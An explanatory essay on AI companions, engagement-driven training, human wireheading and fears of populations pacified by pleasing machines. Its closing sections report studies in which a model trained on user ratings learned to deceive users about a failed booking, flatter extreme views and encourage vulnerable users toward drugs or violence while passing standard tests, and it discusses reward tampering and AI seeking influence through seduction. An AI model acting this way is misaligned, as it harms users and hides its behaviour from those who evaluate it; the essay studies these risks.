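# AI companions, human wireheading and the pacification of populations

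## The argument in outline, and what AI companions are

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Many millions of people now use one, mostly for amusement and advice, though some seek comfort or romance. Some writers on AI worry that companions that are always available and agreeable might weaken people's resistance to control just by pleasing them, so that whoever held power would not need force. In the extreme case, human wireheading, a technology directly produces pleasure, or the drive for it, without the activities and needs that pleasure normally accompanies, and people stop caring about anything else.

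### What counts as a companion

Some AI companions are dedicated apps. A Replika user names and shapes a single companion and keeps returning to it, while Character.AI users chat or role-play with a catalogue of characters, many of them made by other users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers, defines AI companions as applications designed for emotionally engaging interactions and says that some have tens of millions of users. It also cites research in which people unintentionally formed relationships with ordinary chatbots they had opened to get work done. The definition leaves these people out because it depends on the designer's purpose.

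A definition limited to dedicated companion apps would leave out most of the field. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, found that 83% of the people who used AI for social or emotional purposes had used ChatGPT in the past six months, while only 8% had used Character.AI.

Both kinds of product run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to write plausible continuations. Much of what makes the product feel like a person comes from software around the model. A persona is a set of written instructions that the model reads before it replies, giving it a name, a temperament and a way of addressing the user. Memory consists of notes or passages from earlier conversations that the software adds to the model's input, so that on Tuesday the chatbot can ask how Monday's interview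 went. The service also answers within seconds at any hour, which matters a good deal to users. One of Elon's respondents liked that "there's always somebody there that wants to talk". Another called AI "endlessly patient and always polite".

Users can adjust the persona, though most don't. Among Elon's companion users, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. The rest talk to the character the company supplied, which matters for the later question of who does the steering.

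AI companions don't have to keep their users away from other people. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes Noora, a chatbot with which autistic adults practice conversations. In a Stanford study, they developed empathy skills that carried over to conversations with real people. ElliQ, a robot for older adults, reminds its owners to take their medication and to contact other people. Its manufacturer reports that each owner interacts with it about 50 times a day. If that is right, a companion designed to encourage human contact can also be heavily used.

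### How many people use them

Published figures for companion use range from 4% to over 70%. Age explains part of the spread, and most of the rest comes from what each survey counted.

Elon University made headlines with its finding that 27% of American adults who use the internet are "companion users". Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey in May 2026, screened 4,031 adults to find 1,000 such users. To qualify, a person had to use AI chatbots at least occasionally and to have used one in the past six months for any of seven purposes. The most common by far was to amuse or entertain oneself, which was enough to qualify on its own and which 66% of companion users reported. Only 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat.

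*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, reports that about half of adults use chatbots at all. Pew asked about each purpose separately and found that 10% of adults had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. These results agree fairly well with Elon's when similar questions are compared. Of the 27% of adult internet users who qualified in Elon's survey, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely. That is 5.4% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship. The 32% who had discussed their feelings with a chatbot make up 8.6% of adult internet users, against Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice. Lee Rainie, who directs the Elon centre, made a similar correction in the Hindustan Times' *Are we giving up on each other when we befriend AI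 bots?*, saying that only about 8% of the wider population would call a chatbot a friend.

Use is more common among the young. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, a breakdown of the same survey, 7% of adults under 30 had used chatbots for companionship, against 1% of those over 65. The newest international figures come from Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had at some point used AI as company or as a friend, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais*, and among daily users of AI the share was 50%. Gallup used online samples without random selection in 14 of the 16 countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), so the 33% is a poor guide to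 the share among all young people.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that nearly half of the young Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high in quality, but only 12% of the young Poles did. In most countries, the usual rating was middling. About 93% of all respondents had a strong in-person friendship.

The largest figure is for American teenagers, but it is a majority only when the question is broadest. *AI Chatbots Have Moved Quickly from Novelty to Daily Emotional Support* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) cites an official of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates media for families, who said that more than 70% of them use chatbots for companionship and about half do so regularly. The group surveyed 1,060 teenagers in the spring of 2025, and *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction*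 (Gallagher, 2025) reports from its research that one in three used companions socially. Pew asked teenagers about specific purposes and found that 16% used AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support, according to *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026).

These counts don't measure how attached users are to their companions. In Elon's survey of companion users, 36% said they would not miss it at all if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 40% would miss it a bit and 24% would miss it a lot. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family and 11% chose AI. The International AI Safety Report includes a survey of 404 regular companion users, whose main reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity, ahead of wanting company. It also cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users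 show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about a million people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, the base that Bengio and colleagues appear to use for a related estimate.

### Seduction and subversion

The phrase "addictive intelligence" comes from Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024), two researchers at the MIT Media Lab. They open *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’* with the complaint that "AI concerns overemphasize harms arising from subversion rather than seduction." Subversion here means AI systems escaping human control or understanding, while seduction means people letting AI in as friends, lovers, mentors and therapists because they like it. They point out that Replika began as an attempt to bring back a dead best friend. They describe AI companions as both superior and submissive, because a companion can draw on the charm of all human culture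 and requires nothing in return. They think this puts consent in doubt, especially for people whose alternative to an AI relationship is no relationship.

Mahari and Pataranutaporn support their argument with their finding that sexual role-play was the second most popular use in a million logged ChatGPT conversations, but in the Elon survey romantic chat came last of the seven purposes. People surely under-report sex to pollsters, while logs over-represent the people who produce the most text, so neither source establishes how common sexual role-play is.

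Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is the older model for the fear. Its rulers keep order through conditioning from infancy, casual pleasure and a drug called soma, and seldom need force because nearly everyone likes their life.

Mahari and Pataranutaporn are concerned with people who cannot stop using AI companions, while Huxley's subject is a population that no longer wants to be free. Getting from the first to the second takes a good deal of argument, and the evidence for it is thin. Bengio and colleagues allow that losses of individual autonomy could add up until they affect whole societies, but they call such possibilities "highly speculative" and note that nobody has a method for measuring them.

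### The seven premises

Written out in full, the argument has seven premises.

1. Systems that companies train for engagement (measured use, such as minutes, messages or return visits) learn what holds people.
2. People become dependent on these systems, to the point where losing the companion causes distress.
3. Dependence displaces human ties: time and effort that would have gone to people go to a machine.
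4. Whoever runs the companion can steer its users' beliefs and choices.
5. Comforted or absorbed people resist less. Their readiness to oppose those who hold power falls, a change that goes by the name of pacification.
6. Users, companies and laws do not correct any of this in time.
7. The outcome would be bad even if the people concerned were content.

Steering (4) and pacification (5) are separate routes to control, though writers who share the worry often conflate them. A companion that talked its users into marching for a ruler every weekend would be steering them while making them politically active. A companion that never mentioned politics, owned by a firm with no political aims, would pacify its users if it took up the evenings they would otherwise have spent at union meetings, even if it changed none of their beliefs. An experiment in which chatbots fail to change minds is therefore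 not evidence against pacification, nor is a history of well-entertained people who rebelled anyway evidence against steering.

The argument therefore needs only one of the two routes to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each route has a 30% chance of working and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. The real chance would be lower, because both routes rely on people's dependence on AI companions and would tend to fail together.

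Steering someone may require only that they trust the advice, which a person with many friends and no attachment to the chatbot can do. In Elon's survey, 46% of companion users had a lot of trust or complete trust in what AI told them, and 11% had used it to explore whom or what to vote for. Pacification requires more, because the companion must take up enough time or soothe enough discontent to change what people are willing to do. Displacement would make both easier, since a user with few friends has fewer people to contradict the companion and fewer to protest with.

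Wireheading is the extreme form of dependence and pacification. The word recalls the rats whose brains James Olds and Peter Milner wired in the 1950s so that they could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. A wireheaded person would want only the source of pleasure and would have no reason to resist anyone who left it running. Nobody would need to persuade such a person, though anyone able to switch the source off could make a very strong threat. Today's AI companions are far from this, because they work through conversation and their users still get hungry, bored and annoyed.

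Many sceptics would stop agreeing at premise 6. On a panel covered by Broadband Breakfast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned against "moral panic". He argued that earlier debates about media effects often overstated the harm, and he put his trust in resilience and families. Some users do notice the problem. In the Elon survey, 35% thought their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, 27% thought it sometimes wanted to keep them talking, and 20% had asked an AI whether their use of AI was healthy. These figures don't show whether noticing the problem leads anyone to stop.

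Premise 7 is a value judgement, so no survey can establish it. Someone who thinks only contentment matters could accept the other six premises and see no harm to prevent.

### Who would be in control

"Whoever runs the companion" covers three quite different controllers.

AI companions are usually run by firms, which seek engagement as a means to revenue, so premise 1 describes their normal business. Any pacification would be a by-product. If a firm steered its users, it would more likely do so to increase sales or to help in its disputes with regulators than to advance a political programme. The firm can also change the companion's personality or shut the service down, which gives it a power over attached users that no friend has.

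For a ruler, public quiet is the aim itself. A government doesn't have to wait for the market to discover what keeps people engaged. It can fund a companion that loses money, or force a company to change one that people already trust. The argument about rulers therefore holds even if commercial training produces rather dull companions. But a ruler does need access to the systems people use, and needs citizens to keep confiding in those systems once they suspect the government is listening. Only 31% of companion users in the Elon survey had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private, even though they live in a country where companies own the chatbots.

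The remaining possibility is an AI system that no human directs. It might please people to gain influence for its own ends, which would combine Mahari and Pataranutaporn's two categories by using seduction as a means of subversion. Or there might be no plan. A speaker in a transcript on SayIt, an online archive of talks and meetings, equates addictive intelligence with gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over the roles that gave people influence. In the speaker's account, people feel "a little bit relaxed, kind of chill" at each step, and by the end human agency is gone. Since nobody would have ordered this, people who wanted to resist would have trouble identifying anyone to resist.

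## Wireheading: from electrodes in the brain to AI

The popular picture of a wirehead who presses a button, feels bliss and wants nothing else comes from experiments on rats and from a small number of surgical patients. Some of the neuroscientists who have studied that evidence most closely now doubt that most of the brain electrodes produced pleasure at all.

### Electrodes in rats

In 1954, Olds and Milner implanted electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, of rats that then repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate it. Many later experiments used the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres where a weaker current is enough. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats will run uphill over hurdles or endure shocks from an electrified grid to reach a lever that stimulates this tract, and some press it for 24 hours or more until they collapse.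 The paper also includes an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the control. In the story, a mechanic at the air-force base where the experiment took place used a motor from an aeroplane's landing gear to pull the control from the monkey's grip.

In many retellings the rats starve to death, but Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) found no such result when they went back to the experiments for *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*. Olds and Milner killed their rats to examine the brains, so they never measured starvation. Rats did starve themselves in a 1964 experiment by Routtenberg, but he recorded only their weight loss because he needed them alive at the end. However, Turchin and Denkenberger write in their own introduction that Olds and Milner's rats died of exhaustion.

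### Electrodes in people

In the 1950s Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into the brains of institutionalized patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia, depression or other severe conditions. He hoped to find the source of these illnesses in the brain and perhaps cure them with electrical stimulation, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. He targeted the "septal region", a loose name for the septum and several neighbouring structures. Patients could often stimulate themselves by pressing a button on a box, and they typically did so eagerly. In 1964 Heath reported that the stimulation had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees. It never produced an orgasm, according to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*. Researchers disagree about whether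 this kind of stimulation gives pleasure or only a craving for more of it.

Heath's experiments have a bad ethical record. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* recounts that his group had little experience of implanting electrodes, that infections and seizures were common at first, and that the patients with schizophrenia gained little. People confined to a psychiatric institution were also in a poor position to refuse surgery. In the most notorious case, from 1972, Heath and his colleague Charles Moan stimulated the septal region of a young gay man, patient B-19, to try to make him attracted to women, although homosexuality is not an illness. They hired a prostitute as part of the treatment. When B-19 could stimulate himself by pressing a button, he did so more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when staff disconnected him. Heath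 and Moan described him as euphoric, but they were reporting on their own treatment.

The best-documented case of compulsive use came from ordinary pain medicine. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a part of the brain that relays sensory signals, to treat intractable pain. The current also gave her erotic sensations, though no orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current. Over two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Turchin and Denkenberger quote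 the report at length.

Portenoy and colleagues concluded from one patient that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. A single case can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) mentions a similar report from 2005, and Turchin and Denkenberger knew of only a few such cases, all accidental.

### Wanting without liking

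The woman who pleaded with her family to take the button away does not sound blissful. A theory from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, would explain her behavior. They argue that the brain produces two parts of reward separately: liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. Wanting in this sense draws a person's attention and effort, often in response to a cue such as the sight of a syringe, and it can operate without conscious desire.

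The researchers began by assuming, like most of their colleagues, that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced pleasure. To test this, they used facial expressions to measure pleasure in animals. Human babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. When researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, yet they still licked their lips normally when an experimenter ran a sweet solution into their mouths (Robinson and Berridge, 2024, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*). Raising dopamine made rats work harder for food, but they showed no more enjoyment of it.

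Berridge and Elliot Valenstein then used the same measure to test electrode stimulation. They stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site for self-stimulation, and the rats ate at least four times as much as usual. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reports that the rats' faces showed no extra pleasure in the taste of sugar, and if anything showed more disgust. Olds, who had once written of "pleasure centers in the brain", ended his career unsure whether his electrodes had produced pleasure.

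Evidence from people also suggests that wanting something doesn't require enjoying it. Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble, shop or watch pornography, but they don't typically report intense pleasure. In one experiment, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose too weak to feel, while insisting that they were choosing evenly between two placebos. Animals can even come to want something painful. When experimenters paired stimulation of the amygdala with a rod that gave electric shocks, rats climbed over a barrier to touch the rod again.

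Liking seems to depend on much smaller structures. In rats, Berridge and Kringelbach describe "hedonic hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre each, where the right chemical, often an opioid, can double the facial signs of pleasure at a sweet taste. Just outside a hotspot, the same chemical may have no effect on these signs, or may halve them. Human pleasure also seems to depend on opioids. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018), volunteers who were given a drug that blocks opioid receptors took less pleasure in erotic pictures. The drug reduced brain activity when a picture appeared, but not while the volunteers were waiting for it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires may be that the circuits for liking are more fragile than those for wanting.

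Some patients did say that the current felt good. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that people can mistake a surge of wanting for pleasure, because it makes everything around them more attractive. This may be right, but it is hard to test, because people's own reports are normally the best evidence of what they feel. The theory still allows for a blissful wirehead, but it implies that an engineer would have to reach several tiny targets with the right chemistry, and that a crude electrode is more likely to produce someone who can't stop using it than someone who is happy.

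The difference between liking and wanting matters for the argument about control. Philosophers who defend engineered bliss, or who attack it with Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an experience machine, are arguing about liking. Stimulating people's liking might make them content, but stimulating their wanting would make them restless, and they would probably fight anyone who interrupted the supply. A ruler who threatened to cut off the supply would therefore face a dangerous public whenever it ran short.

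### What human wireheading is, and three ways to it

Human wireheading includes stimulating the drive for pleasure as well as pleasure itself, so Portenoy's patient was a wirehead whether or not she enjoyed the stimulation. Electrodes were the original method, but a drug could have the same effect.

Machine wireheading is a separate problem that doesn't involve the human brain. Developers train some AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for good performance. A system that gained access to its stored score could change it to the highest possible number and stop doing the task. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a single AI system that runs the world, wireheads itself and halts. This would harm people because the robots and medical implants it controlled would probably halt or misbehave too.

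People could choose to wirehead themselves, but surgery is a strong deterrent. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a price of $30,000–50,000 for deep brain stimulation, a 3% risk of bleeding in the brain and a 3–5% risk of an infection that requires a second operation. They doubt that people who are not already addicted would accept that price and those risks for fun. They worry more about a gradual route, in which someone gets an implant for another purpose and can adjust where in the brain it acts. Each small adjustment towards the reward system would feel like an improvement.

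A ruler could also supply wireheading to the population. Implanting electrodes in everyone would be far too expensive, so this version of the fear depends on something cheap that people would take home themselves, like soma in Huxley's *Brave New World*.

An AI system could also cause wireheading by carrying out a well-meant instruction literally. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this perverse instantiation: the system meets its goal as worded, but in a way its designers never intended. In one of his examples, a system whose goal is to make people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The work on wanting adds a further problem, because a system that measured happiness by what people kept choosing would give Portenoy's patient a score near the maximum. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a version in which the AI understands its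 instructions correctly. People keep asking it to make their situation a little more pleasant, it complies each time, and the requests eventually lead to wireheading, which nobody asked for at the start.

### Could wireheading bring down a civilisation?

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that ways of stimulating the reward system are becoming more numerous, cheaper and harder to police. They list drugs brewed at home in genetically modified yeast; magnetic, electrical and ultrasonic stimulation from outside the skull; electrode arrays, injectable "neural dust" and tiny robots in the brain; and AI systems that tune games and social networks to each user. Some methods need no equipment, so customs officers have nothing to intercept. The "choking game", in which teenagers cut off their own air for a high, killed at least 82 young people in the United States between 1995 and 2007.

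They still think wireheading alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction, because it is hard to imagine everyone doing it at the same time. Most people who could get hard drugs never try them, and many would rather have a varied life than press one button. A wide choice of artificial pleasures also gives some protection, because moving between them resembles ordinary living.

They do, however, describe several processes that could together lead to decline. People absorbed in artificial pleasure might have fewer children. Opioids can stop a user's breathing. People who neglect food, sleep and medical care die younger, and strong stimulation can leave them unable to enjoy anything else. In experiments with unlimited drugs, most monkeys with access to cocaine or amphetamines died within five days. Others survived for a month, and one of them was eating normally again by the thirteenth day.

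Their argument combines two kinds of evidence that don't fit together well. The deaths come mostly from drugs, while the idea of a pleasure that never fades comes from electrodes, which they concede would carry less risk of overdose because electrical stimulation doesn't affect breathing. The scale is also some way short of collapse, since by their figures drugs caused about 2.6% of American deaths during the opioid crisis.

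One objection is that people differ in susceptibility, and those who abstain will carry on. There is good evidence that susceptibility differs. Robinson and Berridge report that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

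Even if abstainers kept the species from dying out, the population could still fall steeply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of each generation took to wireheading and had no children. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to hold steady, so the women who abstained would need to have 3.0 each. If they had only 2.1, each generation would be 30% smaller than the one before, and after three generations about a third of the original number would remain. If susceptibility were heritable, the share of wireheads would fall over time. Turchin and Denkenberger expect natural selection to have this effect eventually, but they doubt that new technology would leave enough time for it.

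Susceptibility also depends on the product. The figures for heroin describe one fixed molecule, and an AI system that tailored its rewards to each user might addict people whom heroin does not. Nobody has shown that such tailoring can produce addiction at a rate close to heroin's. Abstainers also matter to the political argument because some of them might be the rulers.

### Electrode, drug, game and companion

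The idea of a superstimulus connects electrodes to AI companions. A superstimulus is an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that some birds would try to sit on a giant dummy egg in preference to their own. The birds saw the dummy, as they would see a real egg, whereas an electrode bypasses the senses. If people respond more strongly to an AI companion that never tires of them than to another person, the companion is a superstimulus like the dummy egg. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly suggest that pets might satisfy some of the desire for children.

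| Test | Electrode | Drug | Video game | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it satiate? | Barely; rats press until they drop | Partly; tolerance can set in | Usually; most players tire of it | Apparently, for most users |
| Does it meet a real need? | No, outside medical use | Sometimes, such as pain relief | Some, such as play and company | Possibly, such as comfort and advice |
| Does it require activity? | A button press at most | Little to take, often much to obtain | Yes, and often skill | Yes, conversation |
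| Can the user stop? | In the worst cases, no | Many can; relapse is common | Nearly all can | Most probably can |

The electrode entries describe the extreme cases. Turchin and Denkenberger cite experiments in which depressed people stimulated themselves only while they were depressed, so people may get enough even of an electrode when it relieves a condition such as depression. The companion entries are the least certain. Most companion users in the Elon University survey said they would miss their personal talks with AI only a bit or not at all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can stop using them.

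The analogy holds best for wanting. Robinson and Berridge designed their theory for drugs, but they now think some people develop the same exaggerated response to cues for gambling, food or sex. They describe a compulsion as an urge a person can resist many times, but perhaps not every time. A chatbot on a phone keeps the cue within reach all day, so wanting could outgrow liking in chatbot users too. Researchers have run a four-week trial that measured both.

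The constant availability and agreeableness that worry people most about AI companions may make them less gripping than a slot machine. In rats, a cue that predicts a reward half the time becomes more attractive than one that predicts it every time. Companions that are always available and agreeable have little of this uncertainty, though their makers could add some.

The analogy fails partly because a companion affects users only if they read the message, find it interesting and believe in the character to some degree. A dull or repetitive reply ends the effect. Hunger, work and other people still compete for the user's attention. The need for company is also real, even if a chatbot meets it badly, so a lonely user who gets some relief has a better reason to come back than a rat pressing a lever.

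Companions nevertheless fit some of Turchin and Denkenberger's conditions for a dangerous "super-drug" better than electrodes do. Such a drug would be easy to use, would seem harmless at first and would have long-term effects that are slow to appear. A chatbot needs no surgeon, costs little and has respectable uses. Unlike a fixed current, it can also adjust to each user and talk to them about whom to phone, what to buy and how to vote.

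## How training for engagement can produce systems that exploit social needs

A chatbot can adapt to its users only if it gets feedback on which adaptations work. Under the argument's first premise, that feedback is engagement, so nobody at the company has to know in advance what will keep people using the chatbot.

### The training loop

Suppose a user writes that she has had an awful day. The model might sympathise and suggest that she ring her sister, or sympathise and ask her to tell it everything. The company records how she responds, such as by pressing a thumbs-up button or coming back the next evening. It collects many of these records and adjusts the model to make the kinds of reply that came before good results more likely. Then it releases the adjusted model and repeats the process. If users return slightly more often after "tell me everything", that kind of reply becomes a little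 more common in every round, even if the model doesn't understand loneliness or want anyone to stay.

Ratings and return visits are proxy objectives, measurable quantities that training raises in place of what the designers care about. They are often decent proxies because people go back to things that help them, but they fail when a reply can raise ratings or return visits without helping the user.

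Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies train companions this way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that users' ratings are free, unlike those of paid annotators, and that satisfied users use a product more. They also cite published accounts of firms that retrain models on feedback from live products. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) write that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

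General-purpose models usually get a milder form of this training. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated conversations, although people then use them for months. Whether a reply pleases someone in a five-minute conversation may be a poor guide to what would benefit them over a year.

### Social reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. A standard example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for clearing up mess and knocks over vases to create more. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with social engineering, in which fraudsters build trust to get someone's money or secrets. The paper defines social reward hacking as an AI system's use of social and relational cues to shape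 a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that satisfies short-term rewards in the system's objective at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The short-term reward might be a longer conversation, a better rating or more personal information from the user.

Under this definition, a companion that consoles a widower and gets a five-star rating for it is engaging in social reward hacking only if the consolation leaves him worse off in the long run. This makes social reward hacking hard to detect, because the company gets his rating that night but usually has no measure of how he is doing a year later.

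People respond readily to social cues, even from computers. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Kirk and colleagues recount experiments from some thirty years ago showing that people prefer computers that flatter them. A training process can therefore exploit social needs without discovering anything obscure about psychology, because praise and attention are common in the text that models learn from, and people reward them.

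### What an engagement objective prefers

An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong the pressure could be. A lonely user spends 30 minutes a day with companion A, which helps her enough that she has a 20% chance each week of no longer needing it. With companion B, she spends 60 minutes a day, and the weekly chance is only 2%.

The expected length of use is one divided by the weekly probability of stopping, which gives 5 weeks for A and 50 weeks for B. Expected total use is then 5 × 7 × 30 = 1,050 minutes for A and 50 × 7 × 60 = 21,000 minutes for B, so an objective that counts minutes favours B twentyfold. Longer daily use accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of ten arises because B's user is a tenth as likely to stop needing it in any given week.

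In this example, a company that looks further ahead does worse by its users, because the objective increasingly favours the companion that nobody outgrows. Over the first four weeks, A gets about 620 minutes and B about 1,630, a ratio of 2.6, and the ratio grows as the company counts more weeks.

The calculation doesn't show that B is bad for anyone. B's user might be housebound and glad of the company, and A's user might have left because A was dull. The problem is that an engagement objective treats all these cases alike, so a user who leaves because they have recovered counts as a loss, just as one who leaves in disgust does.

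### When the user's preferences change

Like the discussion so far, most methods for training AI systems assume that a user's preferences stay the same. They treat those preferences as a fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a score to each outcome, and train the system to get a high score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the system can also change the preferences.

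The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. The system looks for the way of acting that gives the highest expected total of rewards. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of cognitive states that the person might be in. A cognitive state θ covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgement. Their "dynamic reward" process is the tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩, with two changes to the standard parts:

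- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probabilities for the next state of the world and the next state of the person together, so the system's action can affect both.
- R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) is a whole family of reward functions, one for each θ, so the same event can get different scores from the same person at different times.

Someone then has to decide whose score counts. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no way of acting is best according to every set of preferences (θ) the person could come to have.

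In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he scores it at −100. But seeing it makes him like them, and he scores each later one at +100. Many recommender systems add up clicks over time, which amounts to scoring each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment. Over three steps, such a system gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for converting him. With any horizon longer than two steps, its best policy is to show Bob conspiracy theories every time.

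Following the original Bob's wishes would protect him, but the same rule would hurt someone who started out with harmful preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts. Each either rewarded undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the system could do nothing.

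One could replace Bob's conspiracy theories with evenings alone with a companion. A new user might be embarrassed to spend three hours a night with it, and six months later she might hate to miss a night. Her ratings would be honest at both times, and the later ones would be higher. Kirk and colleagues call the alignment of an AI system with such a user a "non-stationary target". But the formal model doesn't determine whether her change was for the worse. Few people would say a coach manipulated a man who hated exercise until the coach got him running, yet that man could have exactly the same numbers as Bob.

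### Two simulations

Simulations can show where this pressure leads if somebody first specifies what is good for the simulated person. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) built a grid world whose inhabitant has five levels of need, taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. The inhabitant wanders, stops at a square that meets its current need and stays until satisfied. Each square has a salience, which determines how attractive it is, and a replenishment rate, which determines how well it satisfies the need. Lehman then used an optimiser to redesign the squares that offered belonging.

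When the optimiser's goal was flourishing, measured by how many needs the inhabitant met, engagement rose too. When the goal was engagement, both rose at first. Then the optimiser increased engagement further by filling the grid with very attractive squares that barely satisfied the need for belonging, and flourishing fell. The inhabitant spent so long trying to get enough company that it seldom met its higher needs.

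Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated something closer to AI companions in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In their simulation, loneliness drifts over time, and harm accumulates with each repeated dose of short-term comfort. They compared agents trained for engagement with agents trained for long-term well-being. The agents trained for engagement offered immediate relief but did not reduce the underlying loneliness.

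Neither result is very surprising. Adorno and colleagues built the harm of repeated comfort into their model, and Lehman admits that his findings are intuitive given his assumptions. His inhabitant also follows a fixed rule and can't learn that a square is a waste of time, whereas real people get bored. Lehman's result is useful mainly for showing that engagement and flourishing improved together early in the process. A company that found its users happier as use went up might therefore conclude that the two would always go together.

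### Evidence from language models

Williams and colleagues tested the loop on an actual language model in 2024, using other language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. After each batch of ratings, the researchers retrained the model and repeated the process.

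Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users in therapy-like conversations wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, the model began to provide it, sometimes with practical advice. When a flight booking failed, it told users the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and liked the good news. It agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

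In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had background descriptions that implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while it behaved properly with everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than they had before training.

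For companions, the 2% result is the most worrying of these findings, because an average over all users would hide it. The result depends on how easily a model can recognise vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues put fairly plain clues in the background text. Real users don't come with such explicit labels, but a companion with months of stored conversation has far more information about them. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* describes related research in which fine-tuning language models to win engagement, purchases or votes affected their alignment with social values.

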